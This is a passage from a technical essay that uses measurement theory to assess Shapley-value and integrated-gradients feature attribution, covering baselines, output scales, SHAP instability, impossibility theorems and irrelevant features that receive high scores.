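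Passing the conjoint tests is not enough to justify the Shapley scores. The product $x_1x_2$, with both features limited to positive values, passes because taking logarithms turns it into a sum without changing how it ranks inputs. With baseline (1, 1) and input (8, 2), the conjoint scales, which are logarithms, give the features 3 and 1 in base 2. The Shapley scores are 10.5 and 4.5, a ratio of 7 to 3 rather than 3 to 1. For the two sets of scores to match in general, the output itself has to be a sum, not just rank inputs in the same order as one.

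### When features interact

If the features of $x_1x_2$ can also be negative, even the ranking has no additive representation. When $x_1$ rises from 1 to 2, the output rises from 3 to 6 if $x_2$ is 3, but falls from −3 to −6 if $x_2$ is −3. An additive representation would need both $f_1(2) > f_1(1)$ and $f_1(2) < f_1(1)$, which is impossible. Taking logarithms or applying any other increasing function to the output does not help, because the ranking stays the same.

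With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley formula still gives each feature a score of 3 at the input (2, 3) and −3 at (2, −3). A defender could reply that attribution explains one prediction at a time, so $x_1 = 2$ can contribute differently when $x_2 = 3$ than when $x_2 = -3$. On this view, conjoint measurement requires a single scale for each feature that applies to every input, which attribution was never meant to provide.

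We can take this reply into account by fixing the input and the baseline and ranking sets of features instead. One set ranks above another if the model's output is higher when only the first set's features are present than when only the second set's are. Combining two sets that share no features takes the place of laying rods end to end. Luce and Suppes explain that measurement theorists treat probability in much the same way, by ranking events and combining events that cannot occur together.

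Monotonicity then requires that adding the same feature to two sets never changes how they compare. The spam filter violates this. It gives 0.1 to both an empty message and a message containing only "prize", but adding "free" raises the first to 0.3 and the second to 0.9. An additive measure would have to assign "prize" zero to match the tie and a positive number to match the second comparison, so no additive measure of the words preserves the ranking, even for a single prediction.

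Kumar and colleagues examine what the Shapley value does with a product of $d$ independent features that each average zero. Their value function replaces absent features with draws from the data and averages the output. Because the features are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the result is zero whenever a feature is absent. Only the full set has a non-zero value, and symmetry gives every feature an equal share:

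$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x)}{d}$$

The result doesn't depend on how large each feature's value is. If three features equal 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each scores 1/3. Yet raising the third feature by 0.1 doubles the output, while raising the first by 0.1 increases it by 1%.

Equal scores have some justification here, because replacing any one of the three features with its average of zero would reduce the output to zero. But Kumar and colleagues argue that, for someone who wants to know which changes to the data would alter the prediction most, the Shapley scores of a non-additive model are as uninformative as equal shares would be for a linear one. In a linear model with independent features, by contrast, each score is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's difference from its average, which matches a common idea of importance.

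A failure of additivity does not make measurement impossible. Rizza describes a psychological theory of how well rats solve problems, depending on their food deprivation $d$, the food reward $k$ and their prior learning $h$. The theory ranks performance by

$$[\varphi_D(d) + \varphi_K(k)]\,\varphi_H(h)$$

Here two of the scales add and the third multiplies. Measurement theorists have worked out the conditions under which such a formula fits the rankings. The signed product also has an obvious representation, in which each feature's scale value is the feature itself and the values multiply. Measurement theorists treat the rule for combining scale values as a hypothesis about the system under study, but completeness requires attribution scores to add up whatever the model does with its features.

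### What critics and defenders would ask of a score

Philosophers disagree about how far the representational theory explains measurement. Michell, Tal and Rizza discuss measurement in psychology and physics, so applying their views to attribution requires some extrapolation.

Michell is a realist about quantities. In his view, to measure is to discover or estimate the ratio between a magnitude and a unit, and that ratio exists whether or not anyone measures it. Whether an attribute has such magnitudes is an empirical question, so researchers have to test this first, which Michell calls the scientific task. Only then can they take up the instrumental task of devising ways to estimate the magnitudes.

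Michell argues that most quantitative psychologists had neglected the scientific task since Gustav Fechner founded their field in the nineteenth century. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to a rule. In Michell's account, this definition gave psychologists a justification for the neglect, and its wide acceptance entrenched the neglect. Of 44 psychology books that Michell surveyed, 39 defined measurement in this form, and none gave a definition resembling the one used in physics. Michell (2021), in *Representational measurement theory*, puts some of the blame on the representational theory. He argues that its treatment of measurement as numerical coding let Stevens endorse psychology's claim to be a quantitative science.

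Attribution scores satisfy Stevens's definition of measurement, since a formula is a rule. Michell's standard would require evidence that contribution is a quantity before anyone designed a method to estimate it. Features cannot be laid end to end, but that would not rule this out, because the evidence could be indirect, as it is for temperature and density. However, the evidence could not come from the scoring formula itself.

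Conjoint measurement is one way to look for such evidence. In a review of Michell's work, Shalizi credits it with turning some questions about the validity of measurements into scientific ones. He discusses the psychologist Charles Spearman's theory that a test score is the sum of a general ability and an ability specific to the subject. The conditions of conjoint measurement show how that theory could be mistaken, but Shalizi says psychologists have conspicuously failed to investigate whether it is. Networks should be easier to test than people, since they usually give the same output for the same input and researchers can run them on millions of inputs.

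Tal accepts that the representational theory clarified the mathematics of scales, but objects that it neglected accuracy, error and calibration. He separates an instrument's indication, such as the position of a pointer, from a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires a model of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings interact. For example, a measuring rod expands when heated, so a careful measurement of length includes a correction for temperature.

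On this account, the number that a SHAP program prints is only an indication. To turn it into an outcome, a researcher would need to explain how the network, the baseline and the program's approximations produced it, and say how uncertain it is. If the score is estimated from a random sample of feature orders, sampling more orders would reduce the sampling error but not a difference caused by the baseline. The researcher would therefore have to justify choosing one baseline or treat the results from different baselines as measurements of different things.

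The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes two tests that accounts like Tal's apply. The assumptions behind a measurement must fit what researchers already believe about the quantity, and different instruments must give consistent results. The first test resembles psychologists' demand for construct validity, which is evidence that a score measures the attribute it is supposed to. The second poses a problem in the bicycle workshop, where integrated gradients and the Shapley value gave different scores. If both methods are supposed to measure the same quantity, at least one needs correcting. Otherwise, researchers need to say what quantity each one measures.

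Tal's account is also more lenient than the representational theory in one respect, because it does not require anyone to observe additive relations before assigning numbers. Scientists can refine a quantity and its instruments together. In the nineteenth century, thermometers filled with different fluids gave different temperatures, and scientists chose the expansion of air as a standard after detailed experiments on how reproducible the readings were. The choice was partly conventional but had experimental support. A defender of an attribution method could try to build a similar case, but the uniqueness theorem would be at most one part of it.

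Rizza defends measurement theory against a later paper in which Tal accuses it of two myths. The first is that researchers can find an attribute's structure in raw, non-numerical data before assigning any numbers. The second is that they can detect quantitative structure only by mapping such data to numbers in a way that preserves the structure. Rizza agrees that these ideas misdescribe experimental physics but denies that measurement theory depends on them. Some of its models start from numbers that people assign to sounds and work back to the relations underlying those numbers. Others, including the formula for the rats, don't use a single structure-preserving map.

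Rizza thinks the purpose of measurement theory is to encode empirical information in a form that people can decode. He also warns that a limited set of data can satisfy each condition individually and still have no numerical representation, so researchers have to check whether any numbers satisfy all the observed comparisons at once. Someone who tested a network on a few hundred inputs would need to make this check before claiming that its features had additive scales.

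The spam filter's scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 lose too much information by the decoding standard. A different filter, $0.1 + 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2$, has the same scores for the message with all three words, but it gives 0.6 to a message containing only "free", while the original gives 0.3. Someone who sees only the scores and the baseline output cannot tell which filter produced them. If they instead learned that "free" adds 0.2 and that the pair "free" and "prize" adds another 0.6, they could work out the original filter's output for every message.

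## Baselines, output scales and which comparisons are meaningful

The theorem about rods determines the length scale except for its unit, so a rod that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in where they put zero as well as in their unit, so the ratio of two readings depends on the choice of scale as well as on the temperatures. If it is 20 °C in Rome and 10 °C in Oslo, Rome's reading is twice Oslo's, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50, and the ratio is 1.36.

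### Scale types and meaningful statements

In 1946 Stevens sorted scales by how freely we can change the numbers without losing the information they carry.

| Scale type | Example | Permitted changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | dialling codes for countries | any one-to-one relabelling | same or different |
| Ordinal | pain rated from 1 to 10 | any increasing function | order |
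| Interval | temperature in Celsius | multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | ratios of differences |
| Ratio | length, mass | multiplying by a positive number | ratios |

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, explain that for each of these types, a statement about scale values is meaningful only if the permitted changes never affect whether it is true. A meaningful statement need not be true or even sensible. "A Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane" is meaningful because it is false in both feet and metres.

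Suppose the temperature gap between Rome and Oslo grew from 5 °C to 10 °C over the past month. The gap doubled in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, where it went from 9 to 18 degrees. But some comparisons reverse when the unit changes. Ferrante and colleagues take five temperatures from Paris and five from Rome and compare their geometric means (the fifth root of the product of the five numbers). Paris has the higher mean in Celsius, 5.40 to 5.27, but the lower one in Fahrenheit, 46.74 to 48.17.

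### Choices the theorems leave open

To apply this rule we need to know which changes are permitted. A representation theorem would settle that, but attribution scores don't generally have one. We can instead ask whether a statement about scores stays true when an analyst swaps one choice for another that the uniqueness theorem supports equally well. The theorem for the Shapley value leaves at least four choices open:

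- the baseline, which may be a single input or a whole dataset;
- the method of filling in absent features;
- the output scale, such as a probability or its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$;
- the grouping of the input into features, such as pixels or patches.

Sarpong and Commey consider the value function, which covers the filling in of absent features, often the most consequential choice in Shapley attribution.

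Mukund Sundararajan, who co-invented integrated gradients, and Amir Najmi compared ways of handling absent features in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. Some researchers retrain the model on every subset of features. Others keep the model and average its output over data, or replace absent features with baseline values. All of them can cite Shapley's theorem, but their scores differ so much that Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless".

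One of their examples is a model that outputs $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. Almost all of the data has $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, equally often. One rare case has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, where the output is 25 and the average is about 2.5. Suppose we fill in absent features by averaging over the cases that match the features present. Only the rare case has $x = 5$ or $y = 5$, so knowing either feature raises the expected output to 25. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference of 22.5, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 11.25. The model never uses $x$, but $x$ scores as much as $y$. If the analyst had left $x$ off the list of features, $y$ would have scored 22.5.

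The same thing happened with a linear model of diabetes progression, which Sundararajan and Najmi trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of ten measurements, but the other seven also received non-zero scores. Precise measurements make this worse, because if no other patient shares any of a patient's ten values, each value identifies the patient by itself, and all ten features get equal scores. Counting near matches as matches reduces this problem, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

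Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent features with values from a single baseline, which guarantees a score of zero for any feature the model ignores. They prove a uniqueness theorem for this version too. The theorem still takes the baseline as given, which they regard as useful flexibility. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't change her age, so an analyst can choose a baseline of the same age. Age then scores zero, and the scores cover only what she can change.

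Analysts who have no obvious baseline can average the scores over many baselines, but they still have to decide how to draw them. For example, the model might be $x_1x_2$, with both features equal to 0 in half the data and 1 in the other half. If we draw whole cases, the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features at the input (1, 1). If we draw each feature separately, the average output is 0.25, which leaves 0.75.

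Grouping features also changes their scores. In the bank's loan model, recording savings and a guarantor as one item raised their joint Shapley value from 1/3 to 1/2. Deep SHAP, a fast method for neural networks from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, divides the output layer by layer, so the network's structure determines how features are grouped. For the product of three features, all 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to $x_3$ and 1/4 to each of the others. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets the 1/2 instead. The function is the same in both cases, so these scores violate implementation invariance.

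### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued most about how to fill in absent features. An interventional value function draws their values from the data regardless of which features are present. A conditional value function draws them only from cases that match those that are present. The two functions agree when the features are independent.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each kind of score suits a different purpose. Their example for the interventional version is a bank that has to explain its decisions to rejected applicants. They trained a model to predict defaults on a lending site and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score. They then set the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. As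 they recognise, this was close to guaranteed. Their model computes log-odds as a weighted sum, so a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

An input's conditional score can also fall when raising that input increases the output. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $100x + y$ and the data contain three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With $x$ at 1, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional score of $y$ from about 16 to about −8, because $y = 0$ occurs only alongside $x = 1$ and so indicates a high output. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes from this kind of effect that the conditional approach is "fundamentally flawed" when features are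 correlated, since it treats correlation as causation. This objection is strong if the scores are meant to describe what happens when someone changes an input, but weak if they are meant to describe how informative each input is about the output.

One argument for the conditional version is that the interventional version can create unrealistic inputs. For example, mixing features from different people can produce a ten-year-old with thirty years of work experience. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that interventional scores rely on the model's output for such cases, which don't represent the data. The model's training data may not have included anything like them.

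Chen and colleagues add a case in which the model is used only to find the genes that affect a drug response. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would rather spread credit across correlated genes than miss one that the model left out. However, Chen and colleagues also found that a less sparse model spreads its weight over correlated genes by itself, so changing the value function is not the only remedy.

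In a third dataset, of 25,535 people, they predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. As with race in the postcode example, body mass index received conditional scores even though it was not an input, and including it lowered the scores of the other features.

Kumar and colleagues list having to make this choice as one of the mathematical problems with Shapley scores. Chen and colleagues reply that the choice is not a flaw if the purpose determines it. I find this reply convincing for the bank and the biologist, but it implies that a model and an input do not have a single set of Shapley scores.

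### When the output scale reverses a ranking

Suppose a bank's model uses three warning signs to estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Some of its outputs with a single baseline are as follows.

| Signs present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 99.8% |

When we subtract the Shapley formula for sign 2 from the formula for sign 1, the other four subsets cancel and leave

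$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl([v(1) - v(2)] + [v(1,3) - v(2,3)]\bigr)$$

On log-odds this is half of (1 − 2), or −0.5, so sign 2 scores higher. On probabilities it is half of (0.245 − 0.016), or about +0.11, so sign 1 scores higher. Both scales put the subsets in the same order, from least to most suspicious, but they weight the steps between them differently. Going from 4 to 6 on log-odds is a large step, but it adds less than two percentage points to a probability already near 100%.

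Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated how often explanations of the same model disagree when its output is expressed on different scales. They used a model with two independent features and explained its log-odds, its probability and its yes-or-no decision. In one setting, with a million simulated cases, the explanations of log-odds and probability disagreed about the most important feature in 5.5% of cases and about the sign of a score in 10.7%. For log-odds and the decision, the figures were 10.8% and 23.9%. When the features varied very little, the explanations of log-odds and probability almost always agreed, because the curve that links the two scales is nearly straight over a short range.

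The disagreements about sign arise because Kumar and Chandran average over the data. If both features are at their averages, both score zero on log-odds. But when the average log-odds are positive, uncertainty about the features lowers the expected probability, because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1. Learning a feature's value removes some of that uncertainty, so both features get positive scores on the probability scale.

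The output scale doesn't always matter this much. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the difference between explaining a classifier's raw class scores and explaining its probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows.

Changing the output scale can change the features' shares even when it leaves their ranking the same. In the product $x_1x_2$ from the discussion of conjoint measurement, now with baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 8), feature 1's Shapley share is 30% of the change in output, but 25% of the change in the output's logarithm. Integrated gradients also gives 30% and 25%, but its shares depend on how we record the inputs too. If we record each feature as its logarithm and keep the original output scale, the straight path between the recorded values is a curve between the original ones, and feature 1's share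 falls from 30% to 25%. The Shapley shares stay at 30% and 70% because they depend only on the model's outputs when each feature is at its baseline or input value.

### Which statements survive

The following table applies the test to Shapley scores.

| Change | What survives | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New unit or zero point for the output | signs, order, ratios and shares | the size of a score |
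| Increasing but curved change of output scale, with a single baseline | zeros for unused features; some signs and orderings | ratios, shares and other orderings |
| New single baseline | zeros for unused features | signs, order, ratios and the total |
| Interventional to conditional, with the same data | the total | zeros for unused features, signs and order |
| New grouping of features | the total | a group's score equalling the sum of its members' scores |

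The first row follows from the linearity and dummy axioms. Multiplying the output by 100 multiplies every score by 100, and adding a constant to the output leaves the scores unchanged. With everything else fixed, the scores therefore behave like values on a ratio scale.

Some orderings also stay the same under a curved change of scale. If feature $i$ always gives at least as high an output as feature $j$, whatever other features are present, its score is at least as high on every increasing scale. In the spam filter, "free" alone gives 0.3 and "prize" alone gives 0.1, and adding "hello" to either makes no difference, so "free" outranks "prize" on every increasing scale. The ratio of their scores can still change. On log-odds the scores are 2.87 and 1.52, which raises the ratio from 1.67 to 1.89. The fraud model doesn't meet the condition, because sign 1 gives the higher output alone and sign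 2 gives the higher output alongside sign 3. If adding a feature never lowers the output, its score can't be negative on any increasing scale.

Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of features even in a simple additive model. For $x_1 + x_2$ at the input (3, 4), the scores are 3 and 4 with baseline (0, 0), but 3 and 2 with baseline (0, 2). In additive models, comparisons of one feature across inputs depend less on the baseline. If another input has $x_1 = 5$, the score for $x_1$ is 2 higher than at the first input with either baseline.

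### How much SHAP scores vary in practice

An analyst who has made all these choices may still get different scores from one run to the next, because SHAP programs usually estimate the scores from random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on four datasets in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They explained each prediction five times, each time filling in absent features from a new sample of 100 cases, the size used in SHAP's official tutorials.

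Explanations were least stable for a neural network trained on a credit dataset of 45,000 people. With the network and the applicant held fixed, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A method that selects more representative cases lowered this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, about credit and diabetes, the usual top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs, but retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than drawing new cases did. Explanations could be unstable even when predictions were confident.

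The scores themselves changed little. When several features have similar scores, a small change is enough to reorder them, so "this feature added about 0.05" may stay true across runs even if "this was the main reason" does not. Lenders rely on the less stable ranking when they give applicants an ordered list of reasons.

More computation can reduce this kind of variation. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations became more stable as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 cases. But in one of their own settings, with 9,000 people and samples of 100, each run already took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. They also warn that they could not fully control the software's random choice of feature subsets, so the new samples may not account for all the variation.

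A remedy that needs less computation is to replace the sample with a few typical cases found by clustering. The runs then agreed much more closely. On the large credit dataset, however, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on the full training data by more than a threshold set using randomly shuffled rankings. Replacing the data with typical cases changes the value function, so the scores are consistent across runs but measure a different quantity. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how scores vary over several runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation.

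### Are strict scale rules too strict?

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued over whether rules like Stevens's forbid useful work. A common measure, reciprocal rank, scores a search 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the page, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and 0 if there is none. Researchers then average the scores over many searches. Critics, including Fuhr, object that the drop from first place to second equals the drop from second place to no relevant result at all. They conclude that the scale is only ordinal, so averages are not meaningful. Ferrante and colleagues propose replacing such scores with evenly spaced ones.

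Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies with an example about salaries. A university pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the steps in pay are uneven, but if ten professors cost $8,250 a week, their average salary is $825. Moffat argues that averaging is legitimate whenever something outside the data fixes the numbers, as the pay scale does here. If users value a relevant result in second place half as much as one in first place, reciprocal rank is the right measure of a result's value to them. Evenly spaced scores would imply that dropping from 99th place to 100th matters as much as dropping from first to second.

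Ferrante and colleagues answer that having a reason for the numbers does not give them the properties of an interval scale, and that Moffat confuses "meaningful" with "sensible". They go too far when they also deny that one can average the salaries, because the average salary is a statement about dollars and remains true when we convert the dollars to euros. It would fail only as a statement about average academic rank, and Moffat does not claim that it is one.

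Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, take a position between the two. They see no reason to assume that the usual measures are interval scales, but they want researchers to study how much users value different results instead of spacing the scores evenly. To test the effect of the strict rules, they split a set of searches into random halves 100 times and checked whether both halves led to the same conclusion about which of two search engines was better. The conclusions matched more than 90% of the time with average reciprocal ranks, but only about 80% of the time with medians, which the strict rules allow. Averages were therefore more repeatable, though a repeatable result can still be about a quantity that users don't care about.

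The bank with the fraud model can use Moffat's defence. If it refunds its customers, its expected loss on a payment is the amount multiplied by the probability of fraud. A rise of ten percentage points therefore adds the same amount to that expected loss anywhere on the scale, which is not true of a rise of one unit of log-odds. This gives the bank a reason to explain probabilities, and the opposite ranking on log-odds is no reason to doubt the result.

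The defence covers only the choices that the bank's purpose settles. A bank interested in expected losses could still use either a typical payment or one with no warning signs as the baseline, and that interest is no reason to average over every order of adding the signs. An investigator who asks only which sign was "most important" hasn't chosen between probabilities and log-odds, so the model's outputs support either answer.

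## What a score lets a user infer about the model's behaviour

An analyst who has settled the baseline, the output scale and the grouping of features, and has calculated the Shapley scores exactly, may still be unable to answer simple questions about the model from those scores. For example, imagine two fire alarms, each with a smoke sensor and a heat sensor. One alarm sounds (output 1) only if both sensors detect something (AND), and the other sounds if either does (OR).

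Suppose both sensors are active in each alarm, and neither is active in the baseline. If the sensors turn on one at a time, the second adds 1 to the AND alarm's output, and the first adds 1 to the OR alarm's output. Averaging over the two orders gives every sensor in both alarms a score of 1/2. But if the smoke sensor failed, the AND alarm would fall silent and the OR alarm would keep sounding.

Different models can get the same Shapley scores because there are too few scores to distinguish them. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) notes that a game on $n$ players has $2^n - 1$ free values, one for each non-empty subset, while a rule returns only $n$ scores. With ten features, 1,023 values are reduced to 10 scores. Because the Shapley formula is linear, there are 1,013 independent ways to change the game without changing any score. With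 two features there is one way, which is to raise the value of each feature alone by the same amount and leave the value of the pair unchanged. For example, raising both individual values from 0 to 1 turns AND into OR.

A Shapley score loses information, as every summary does, but it still supports some conclusions. The score is an average of the changes in the model's output when a feature is added to different subsets of the other features, so at least one of those changes must be as large as the score. If the smoke sensor scores 1/2, adding it raises the output by at least 1/2 in some situation, though not necessarily the one the user has in mind. A score of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect, because positive and negative changes can cancel.

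### Testing a hypothesis with scores alone

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis about how the output responds when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value and the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability that depends on them.

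Specificity and sensitivity measure how good such a test is. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case among all the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. If the user ignores the scores and guesses, the two add up to 1. For example, tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

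The main theorem is that, for any complete and linear attribution method, no test based on the scores can do better than this:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Both SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, the linearity and dummy axioms require each feature to get the score that its own function would give it.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

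- The feature can take any value in the interval around its current value, and the baseline puts some weight outside that interval. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the interval is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave as either hypothesis requires near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

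### How two opposite models get the same score

The proof constructs models to meet its requirements. Suppose an applicant's income is 50 and the baseline income is 20, both in thousands, and two models give the following outputs, with straight lines between the points.

| Income | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

By completeness, income has a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both models. Yet a small raise would help the applicant in model A and hurt them in model B. Adding terms that depend only on other features would not change income's score.

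The same construction works for any behaviour between 40 and 60 and any score $s$. We set the output at an income of 20 to $F(50) - s$ and join it to the rest with a straight line. If the baseline is a distribution instead of a single income, we adjust the slope outside the interval until the average output over the baseline is $F(50) - s$.

For any two hypotheses, we can therefore find two models with identical scores, one fitting each hypothesis. A test that uses only the scores rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $h$ for both models. Its specificity is at most $1 - h$ and its sensitivity is at most $h$, so their sum is at most 1.

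Both models in the table can be parts of an additive model, the kind for which attribution scores are best justified. The score of 0.2 correctly measures the difference in output between earning 50 and earning 20, but it doesn't show how the output changes between 50 and 55.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, which means advising people on what to change to get a different decision. Models A and B call for opposite advice, so a positive score does not show that raising the feature would raise the output. The other use is finding spurious features, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A third model could be flat at 0.5 between incomes of 40 and 60 and still give income a score of 0.2, while a model with a steep slope over that range could give income a score of zero. The score therefore does not show whether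 the output responds to small changes in the feature.

As an example of the risk, they quote a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria "had no effect" on the measure of survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because its proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion can also score zero when its positive and negative effects cancel.

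### Eight datasets

Attribution scores might let a user infer more about real networks than about the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset, with average accuracies between 80% and 100% on the seven classification tasks. For each network, they took 20 test inputs and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

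They then checked whether the scores could predict how the output changed. The recourse task was to predict whether raising a feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. The spurious-feature task was to predict whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparable cases. They tried 40 thresholds for each task and plotted the results as curves rather than reporting one error rate.

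The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients lay close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. These three methods use only the model's behaviour near the input. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods were close to random guessing.

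The recourse experiment tested SHAP with an unfavourable rule, which treated a score above the threshold as a prediction that raising the feature would help. Even in a linear model, this rule fails when a helpful feature has a below-average value, because its SHAP score is then negative. A user who knows the value and the average could still recover the feature's weight by dividing the score by the difference between them. Integrated gradients avoids this problem if the baseline sets every feature to its minimum, and that baseline generally did better in the experiments than one at the average. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect how the experiment used the scores. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it covers every possible way of using them.

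### Asking the model directly

Gradients have an advantage for questions about very small changes because they measure the effect of such changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood, while complete and linear methods may do no better than guessing. How small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at a point and steep just beside it. The theorem as printed uses one neighbourhood for all models, but its proof uses one that depends on the model.

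Running the model on altered inputs is more dependable. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output never moves by more than the largest change in any pixel, about 20,000 random variations would reveal such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

Their formula does not account for models whose output changes only when all ten pixels are near one end of their range. Random sampling could need more than 22 million evaluations to detect such a change. A regular grid with three values per pixel always detects it with $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ evaluations. A single pixel needs only three. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the grid is better suited to questions about a few pixels than to a search through a whole image.

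### Irrelevant features with high scores

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what happens near an input, whereas Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé ask which features guarantee the output. The latter three have published a series of examples in which exact SHAP scores give the wrong answer to their question. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) was one of the first papers in the series.

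Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, use a small regression tree:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). When $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 for any value of $x_2$.

The SHAP scores lead to the opposite conclusion. If absent features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.75. Knowing that $x_1 = 1$ changes the average to 1, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ changes it to 1.25, and knowing both changes it to 1. So $x_1$ adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, which average to a score of 0. $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which average to a score of 0.25. The entire score for $x_2$ comes from cases in which $x_1$ might have been 0.

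The three researchers call a feature relevant if it is in some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. According to *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an irrelevant feature is also never in a minimal set of features that someone could change to alter the output. In the tree, $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that the problem extends beyond a four-row table. It proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, some classifier gives its largest absolute score to an irrelevant feature. It also constructs continuous models with two features that range from 0 to 2. At the input (1, 1), the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores $\alpha$, which can be any nonzero number. These models obey a limit on how fast the output can change, and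 smoothing their kinks produces versions with as many derivatives as desired. Smoothness alone therefore does not prevent the problem, although these results do not show how often it arises in trained models.

The proposed correction keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function. The new function gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the tree, the sets $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ have value 1 and the others 0, so the scores become 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In general, a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

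The correction doesn't recover all the information that Shapley scores lose, such as whether an alarm needs both sensors or only one. In the AND alarm, only the two sensors together guarantee the output, while in the OR alarm either sensor alone does. The new value function therefore produces the same two games as before, and every sensor still scores 1/2.

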